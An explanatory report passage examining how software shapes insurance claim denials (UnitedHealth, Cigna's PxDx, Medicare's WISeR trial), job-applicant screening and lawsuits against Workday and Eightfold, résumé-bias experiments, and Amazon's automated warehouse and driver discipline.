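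Such records could help test whether physicians made the decisions. If they did, actual stays should often differ from the forecasts by several days, and staff who approved longer stays should not have suffered for it. By late September the suit had forced the company to turn over internal information, Potter wrote, but the court had not decided whether UnitedHealthcare broke its contracts. ArentFox Schiff does not expect the documents themselves to become public.

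Humana also used naviHealth's services, and according to Potter it faces a class action of its own on nearly identical facts.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. A medical bill carries codes for what the doctor did and for the patient's condition, and Cigna keeps a list of the conditions for which it will accept certain tests and procedures. The software compares the codes with the list and can approve the claim automatically if they match. Otherwise, one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, receives the claim as a denial to sign.

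In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50. Internal documents showed that the company's doctors used the method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

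At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate. She and two colleagues accounted for most of the total. The average may overstate how carefully doctors reviewed claims, because a doctor who submits 50 denials with one click has not spent 1.2 seconds looking at any of them.

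Cigna worked this way to avoid the cost of having staff review each claim before refusing it. Normally, a nurse and then a medical director would look at a claim before Cigna refused it on medical grounds. Former executives said that this could cost a few hundred dollars, so small bills were cheaper to pay than to refuse. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, and that requiring them to would be inefficient. He argued that the list caught unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less.

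In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. It added the test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would let it turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review had cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna stood to save. Automation therefore made small claims worth refusing, as well as speeding up refusals that Cigna would have made anyway.

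A mismatch between codes is weak evidence that a test was unnecessary. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

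Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. That is a real difference from nH Predict, although an unexpected bill may discourage a patient from having the next test. In court, the company argued that the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approves, so a denial rate cannot be calculated from the 300,000 denials.

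Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, but some could not prove that PxDx had reviewed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that PxDx had not reviewed their claims and that they could not sue over its use. Borrowers in Germany had the same problem of proof with credit scores. Even a patient who receives the letter may not know what it means. Randall Rentsch's letter mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's article.

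The judge also found that none of the six had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, though he let them amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed the suit to proceed without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law. By August 2026, two of the original plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients file their case for a class action by 29 October and finish arguing it in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

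### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS chose a different technology company for each state and plans to run the trial through 2031.

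The doctor's office sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company uses AI to help check them against Medicare's coverage rules. The company can approve a request immediately, but a human clinician must review every denial. Humata Health, which handles requests in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that it approves 88% of requests immediately. A nurse and a physician review the other 12% and approve many of them.

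Early figures from Texas suggest that this review can make a large difference. About 62% of requests there passed at first, and 84% had passed after a physician looked at the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first check, or about 58%. They would not have changed so many if they had merely been signing off the software's output. The figures also suggest that the first check alone would have turned away many patients whose treatment a physician considered justified. However, they come from one state over a short period, and the other companies may work differently.

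The companies whose clinicians check the software have a financial reason to refuse requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that these companies receive a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, whereas Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores also reduce its pay.

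Accounts differ on who makes the final decisions in the trial. A software engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that CMS employees do, and that the AI is not very different from text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. But in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

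### Backlogs and refusals

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the records, about 1,000 pages of which EFF released in September. The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours but often did not, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of the two, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. EFF also found that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, a fairly weak deterrent.

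CMS had noticed some of these problems itself. Letters that became public in October show that it confronted four of the six companies between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and Virtix had sent some that were blank or incomplete. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a short start-up period and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

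The Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Medicare bore the cost of the unfinished software, but patients still had to wait. Innovaccer's online portal missed its extended deadline in February, and in March doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer.

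The most detailed figures on delays come from hospitals in Washington state. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, gives the results of the state hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer, even on urgent requests, and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections. Cantwell opposes the trial and the hospitals dislike the paperwork, so neither is a neutral source, but CMS's own records also show long waits.

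Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired postman, needed one of those injections for severe back pain. Virtix's review ended in a denial on 4 March. His doctor appealed, and approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but the provider refused while the appeal was pending.

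### The case for the trial, and attempts to end it

The government has a serious argument for checking these services. Yaver (2026), who criticises the trial in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order more than patients need. CMS cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste, and chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or of little value to patients. Its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said the trial would protect people from unnecessary and often costly procedures. Doctors who keep a high approval rate may eventually earn an exemption from the checks.

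KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) expected only a modest effect in the first year. The services WISeR covers made up 5.3% of spending in Medicare's outpatient and doctors' programme in 2024, and about 207,500 people in the six states used them. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that spending, mainly because their average price per treatment had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Prior authorization does not lower prices, but a separate national payment rule does, and CMS expects it to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Nationally, however, 86% of the patients who use the listed services are treated for orthopaedic pain, so WISeR's burden falls mostly on them.

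The trial has nevertheless reduced the number of procedures. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises research that Neprash and Barnett published in *JAMA* in October, which used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Relative to other states, steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but postponed did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the procedures that did not take place would have been wasteful. Edgerly's delayed injection would have counted as a reduction in March and as an ordinary procedure when he later got it.

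Members of Congress have tried several times to stop the WISeR trial. The House Appropriations Committee voted to ban funding for it in September 2025 and again in June 2026, but the final spending law left out the first ban and the bill containing the second stalled. In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, which allowed a repeal resolution that a minority in the Senate could not block. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

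### The step each system settles

UnitedHealth's software sets the expected length of care for a patient like this one. The company says a physician then decides when payment stops. If the 1% target worked as the families allege, the software largely determined that too. The records from the Minnesota case are the best hope of finding out whether it did.

In practice, Cigna's PxDx system decides to refuse a claim, although a doctor signs the refusal. When Cigna added a nerve test to the system's list, it expected to reject thousands of claims of a kind it had previously paid, even though nothing about the patients had changed. Doctors signed after the outcome was fixed, and their reviews averaged 1.2 seconds, which left no time to change it.

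Under WISeR's rules, software can approve a request on its own, and only a clinician may refuse one. The Texas figures suggest that clinicians there did refuse requests. But while a request sits in a backlog for weeks, the patient goes without treatment and has no decision to appeal.

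## Who passes a job screening

Most people who fail a job screening hear nothing, or get a short email that gives no reason. They rarely learn whether a person read their application. They have no contract with the employer and usually nobody to appeal to, whereas a patient waiting in a Medicare backlog has a doctor's office to chase the request.

Employers automate screening largely because of the volume of applications. Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to collect and process them. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications for every offer. The figures come from a Workday witness in a lawsuit over the company's screening tools.

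### From application to shortlist

Suppose a manufacturer advertises a customer support job and 400 people apply through its website. They first answer knockout questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the country and whether they can work weekends. The employer writes the rule by choosing the questions and the acceptable answers, and the software automatically rejects anyone who gives a different answer.

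Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, and 88% thought their hiring systems screened out qualified, highly skilled people who did not match the exact criteria in the job description. Many of the companies also filtered out anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, including people who had been ill or looking after a child.

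Next, a parser reads each résumé and sorts its contents into fields for employers, dates, qualifications and skills. An unusual layout can cause errors. If the parser attaches a date to the wrong job, someone who has worked steadily may appear to have been unemployed for two years. Some websites let applicants review and correct the completed fields.

The software then compares the fields with the job description. Workday's tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the application and the job description and reports how well they match. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists the labels an employer may see, including "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Other tools score or rank applicants.

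Some employers add an automated interview, in which the applicant records answers on video or talks to an AI voice agent on the phone. The software sends the employer the recording and a transcript, and sometimes also scores the answers.

Finally, a recruiter opens the list. If 300 applicants are left and she spends five minutes on each, reading every application will take 25 hours. She starts with the best matches, reads 40, invites eight and fills the job. When she closes the vacancy, the system sends everyone else the same rejection email, whether or not she read their applications.

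The software's ranking kept the man at number 212 from being considered, although no rule told it to reject him and the recruiter never decided against him. If it had put him at number 12, she would have read his résumé. She judged the people at the top for herself, so the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired. The same system can therefore make recommendations about the applicants at the top and decisions about those ranked too low for the recruiter to read.

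### How many employers use AI to screen

Estimates of the share of US employers using AI in hiring vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that "numerous surveys" put the share above 80%, but names none of them.

*2025 Talent Trends* (SHRM, 2025), a survey of about 2,000 HR professionals by the largest US association of human resources staff, found much lower figures. About 43% said their organisation used AI for HR work. Of those, 51% used it in recruiting, and 44% of that smaller group used it to screen résumés, which works out to roughly 10% of all organisations in the survey. Among those using AI in recruiting, more used it to write job descriptions, which doesn't screen out applicants.

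The survey is almost two years old, so the share has probably risen. It also counts organisations rather than applications, and a company that receives 100,000 applications a year has much more reason to automate than one that receives 50.

Court filings from November 2026 provide a second, rougher check. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's account of some 600 employers that had turned down people who joined the lawsuit. Only 112 of them, or about 18%, had switched on any of the AI features at issue. All of the roughly 600 employers used Workday, so an employer can have software with AI features without using AI to screen applicants.

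### How a ranking produces disparate impact

US law can hold an employer responsible for disparate impact even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers usually look for it by comparing selection rates, the share of each group that passes a given step.

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply to a large employer, and the ranking shortlists 200 of the younger group and 120 of the older group. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978, written for race and sex, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a million times.

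If the recruiters then hire one in ten of the people on the shortlist, whatever their age, they hire 20 younger people and 12 older ones, and the ratio is still 0.6. Fair treatment at the last step doesn't help people who never reached it, so having a person make the final choice is a weak defense against a claim of disparate impact.

A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can still win by showing that its criterion is relevant to the job or, in an age case, that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for some hiring tools, but only for race and sex.

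The federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact a low priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Private citizens can still sue, and a rejected applicant brought the most important case so far.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a degree in finance and has worked in IT support and customer service. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

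In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin (2024) describes how Mobley usually applied for jobs. He clicked on an advertisement, arrived at a Workday page on the employer's website, created an account and uploaded his résumé. The résumé showed that he graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college, in 1995, so a reader could infer his race and approximate age. Many employers also required a skills or personality test, which he believes could reveal his depression. He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

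A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 2024 average of one offer for every 13 applications, about 380 in a million people who each sent 100 applications would be rejected every time by chance alone. The real number would be higher, because some people apply for jobs that suit them badly. The timing is better evidence that software rejected him, but knockout questions, which employers write, can also trigger a rejection at one in the morning.

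The discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. In July 2024 she accepted one of his new theories, that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The federal laws he relied on define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, so a company cannot avoid those laws by handing its hiring to somebody else. She rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate.

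The agent theory depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. If an employer sorted applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignored the older ones, the spreadsheet software's maker would not be the employer's agent. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. Under this reasoning, a vendor may be partly responsible for how its software ranks applicants, but not for rejections based on an employer's knockout question.

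On 16 May 2025 she preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer received that result. They also meet it if Workday rejected them automatically.

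Workday had argued that nobody could belong to this group because the company does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" score for skills could count as a denied recommendation, even if the software cannot reject people by itself. This resembles the reasoning about the man at number 212. She left the two sides to work out which scores count as recommendations, for instance whether "good" does.

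The standard for preliminary certification is lenient. Certification allows other applicants to be notified of the case and join it, but doesn't mean the court believes the allegations. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might receive an invitation to sue. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to deny people notice of the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she expanded the group in July 2025 to include applicants screened with AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

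### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported, partly because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has long read the law as covering applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court may still side with Workday, which would end the largest part of the case.

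In June Lin also let people living outside California pursue claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this makes Workday directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. Lin allowed a cancer survivor to argue that the software used medical leave and similar breaks from work as proxies for illness. She threw out two new claims, one about Asian American applicants and one about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

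Workday did much better in a May ruling on evidence. A magistrate judge let it keep the data from its own bias tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the same records from Workday.

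Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may well be true, but the plaintiffs cannot see the tests.

### Workday's case that its customers decide

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It argued that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time.

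Some of this argument is convincing. Employers turn the features on or off and configure them, and two different companies built them using different data. A recruiter with 15 applicants may read every application and ignore the labels, while one with 3,000 may open only those marked "strong". Because the software's influence varies so much, it is hard to treat every applicant's experience as the result of one policy. But the second example also counts against Workday, because there the labels determine which applications get read.

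Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This counts against the plaintiffs, but only weakly, because most applications fail with or without AI. Finding a disparate impact would require comparing how often older and younger applicants passed the screening at each group of employers.

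Nobody has done that for age. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and Bot Mutiny adds that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages. Earlier in the case, in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she had criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for doing little to gather the evidence they needed.

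Workday also argues that, for the great majority of the 15,000, no evidence shows that its AI scored them. It told the court in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's skills score if the customer agreed, so the two sides could check. A more useful record would show which applications a recruiter opened. Workday's account would be well supported if recruiters opened "low" applications nearly as often as "strong" ones, but if they hardly ever opened them, the label worked as a rejection. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

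### The claim that a score is a consumer report

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, was filed in California in January 2026. It relies on consumer-reporting law, as Mills notes, so the applicants who sued don't need to prove that the tool treats any group worse. Eightfold sells software that ranks candidates by their "likelihood of success". According to HR Dive, the applicants claim that the company collected information about them from unverified outside sources and built reports on them without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide.

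The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for regulating credit bureaus, also covers reports about a person's character or personal characteristics that employers use in hiring. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get their written permission. If it plans to reject someone because of the report, it must first give them a copy, and they can dispute any inaccuracies.

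A court still has to decide whether Eightfold is a reporting agency, and much depends on what the company does with the data. It resembles a credit bureau if it gathers information about people from many places and sells an assessment of them, but is closer to the maker of a filing system if its software only sorts résumés an employer has already received. The law can also cover a report even if it contains a prediction instead of a list of debts.

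If the applicants win, the man at number 212 might get to see his score and correct a wrong date in his work history. He could not demand a better ranking, and the recruiter would still not have to read past the first 40. But he would know that a score existed, which most applicants today do not. Such a right would also produce the evidence that the plaintiffs in the Workday case lack.

### What résumé experiments have found

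The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a model that an Amazon team began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The model marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed those effects but could not be sure the model would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

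Researchers now test for bias by changing one detail of a résumé and keeping the rest the same. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three models that turn text into lists of numbers, which a computer can use to measure how close a résumé is to a job description. They put 120 names associated with Black or white men or women on more than 500 real résumés and compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

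The 85% is the share of tests in which a bias appeared, where each test covered one model and one occupation. People often misread it as the size of the bias or as the percentage of selected people who were white.

Chatbots that judge résumés have shown a different pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and backgrounds. The chatbots scored women somewhat higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

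Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for the same job, one with a male name and one with a female name, then asked again with the names swapped. The models picked the woman 57% of the time. They picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. When the models rated each résumé separately, the difference between men and women nearly disappeared.

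The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and the prompt. An employer cannot assume that a tool is fair because a different one passed a test, or that it is biased against women because Amazon's was. Most of these models are now out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that such a small change in the set-up can alter them.

Language models that screen résumés can also favor their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite more than 2,000 résumés written by people, then judge both versions. The models tended to prefer their own versions, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple countermeasures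 reduced the bias by more than half.

This bias doesn't correspond to any group that discrimination law protects, and an applicant can hardly guard against it without knowing which model the employer uses. Someone whom one recruiter dislikes can try others with different preferences, but if every company uses the same model, the same bias could count against that person each time. Mobley suspects something like this, although the differences between Workday's features and settings make it less likely than if every employer ran an identical ranking.

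None of these experiments compared the software with the people it replaces, who are not neutral either. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. That gap is in the same range as the chatbots' effect on hiring, though the studies measured different outcomes and some of those employers may have used screening software. Employers also cannot count on recruiters to correct a biased ranking, since experiments suggest that many follow the advice they get.

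### When an AI interviews and people decide

The most favourable evidence for AI in hiring comes from a field experiment at a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interview and the applicant's standardised test score, then decided whom to hire.

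About 9.7% of the applicants interviewed by AI received a job offer, against 8.7% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results. The share of applicants who started work was 18% higher with AI interviews, and the share still in the job after 30 days was 17% higher. Since these two increases are almost the same, the extra people hired seem to have stayed at about the same rate as everyone else. The first month's employment therefore gives no sign that the company simply lowered its standards.

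Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked it, and people in both groups rated their interviews about equally. In the transcripts, the AI drew out more of the information that matters for hiring, which may explain the better results. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and about another 7% had technical problems.

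This is a difficult case for anyone who objects to AI in hiring as such, because the software did a job that people used to do and more applicants got work as a result. But the software had very little delegated power. In the terms used for insurance claims, it informed the decision by gathering evidence, and a recruiter with access to that evidence judged every applicant. The recruiters also gave the test more weight after an AI interview, so they were not simply deferring to the machine.

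We therefore can't tell from the experiment what would happen if the AI also chose whom to hire, or if it ranked the 70,000 applicants and recruiters read only the top few thousand. The experiment covered entry-level jobs at one company, where recruiters also had test results as evidence and a month is long enough for a reasonable first check on a new employee. An employer hiring a senior engineer might need years to find out whether it chose well, and it would never find out how the people it turned away would have done.

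The results do give companies a reason to automate more of the screening. Once an employer has a transcript of every interview, reading them becomes the slow part, and a language model can score a transcript in seconds. The applicant would have the same interview and would not know that the score now determined whether a recruiter read the transcript.

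## Who is disciplined or dismissed

Employers can use software to measure their employees' work all day. The software may only measure, or it may also recommend a warning when the results are poor, or dismiss the worker.

Employers use software to monitor workers much more often than to punish them. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that automatic systems monitor the working hours of 37% of workers in the EU. In another European survey, reported in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of respondents said that a computer program monitors their performance to at least some extent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six of them, and only 14% said their firms had software for sanctioning poor performance. Most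 of the evidence about dismissal comes from court papers, leaked letters and interviews about a handful of companies.

### How a warehouse target becomes a dismissal

Workers in Amazon's warehouses scan the items they handle. Software uses the scans to calculate how many items each worker handles in an hour and how long they go without scanning, which Amazon calls "time off task". It compares these figures with a target and generates a warning if the worker falls short. Several warnings can lead to dismissal. A few written rules are enough to do all of this without machine learning.

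The best-known account comes from a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent in September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The letter, obtained by the technology site The Verge, concerned a man who had complained of his dismissal from a Baltimore warehouse. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* quotes the letter's statement that Amazon's system generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce there.

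Amazon denied that an automatic system dismisses anyone. It told reporters that the lawyer's statements about the system were wrong and that it was correcting them with the NLRB, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. It also said that managers can intervene. The lawyer's account had helped the company answer an accusation that it dismissed someone for an unlawful reason, because it implied that no supervisor was involved. When the company was later accused of firing people by machine, it benefited from saying that managers had a role. The letter probably deserves more weight because it went to an agency that could have checked it, but the lawyer may have misunderstood the system.

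Even if managers could intervene, the software had considerable power. According to the letter, a manager could stop a warning if the worker had a good explanation for being away from their station. That puts a human on the loop, so the warning stands if the manager is too busy to ask. Knowing how many dismissals managers in Baltimore stopped would settle much of the dispute, but neither side's published account includes that number.

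The 300 dismissals are well documented, then, but the lack of human review is not.

### Thirteen thousand notices

Citing court papers from another case, Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", a term that covers warnings, suspensions and dismissals, at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020. About 5,300 people worked there. A New Jersey warehouse with about 4,200 workers issued more than 15,000, and one in Connecticut with about 4,800 issued more than 5,000.

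That is about 2.5 notices per worker in Staten Island, 3.6 in New Jersey and one in Connecticut. These figures are rough because people join and leave during the year and some of the headcounts date from several months later. But the gap between the sites is a reason to doubt that software applying one set of rules produced all the notices. Amazon acknowledged that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached.

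Some thresholds were very tight. Amazon warned one worker about possible termination when he scanned 164 items an hour against a target of about 175, although he had beaten the target for weeks. Another received a notice for four errors in a week in which he picked more than 15,800 items correctly, or about one error in 4,000. A third was off task for six minutes and received a reprimand before the shift ended.

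Gerald Bryson, who counted stock for Amazon on Staten Island, slowed down after a warning about mistakes. He was then warned for counting 295 items an hour instead of 478, so he sped up and got more warnings for errors. Amazon eventually praised him for accurately counting nearly 8,000 items in four days, but he said his feet swelled and his body ached. Amazon dismissed him in 2020, though not over his speed or errors. A judge found that the company had fired him illegally for protesting about safety, and Amazon appealed.

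Amazon told Reuters that the old notices did not reflect its current policies, and that since 2021 it had averaged time off task over a longer period. It called its goals fair and "based on what the majority of the team is actually accomplishing". If everyone speeds up to avoid a warning, a target set this way can rise too, and a minority will still miss it.

Workers also need to know their targets. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging that undisclosed quotas had put its warehouse workers' safety at risk (Weber, 2024, *California fines Amazon $5.9 million, saying it worked warehouse employees so hard*).

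### Amazon Flex and the locked gate

Amazon's Flex drivers are contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes how software tracks whether they arrive at the depot on time, deliver within the expected window and follow customers' instructions. The software places each driver in one of four categories, from "Fantastic" to "At Risk". Drivers whose standing falls too low receive an email and can no longer log in. They have ten days to appeal, and can pay $200 to take the dispute to arbitration.

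Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, had driven for Amazon Flex for almost four years with excellent ratings. In August 2020 Amazon began sending him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were locked and the office was shut. He phoned the customers and driver support but still could not get in. Another time a parcel locker would not open, and his rating took six weeks to recover. On 2 October he woke at 3 a.m. to look for a route and found that Amazon had dropped him as a driver.

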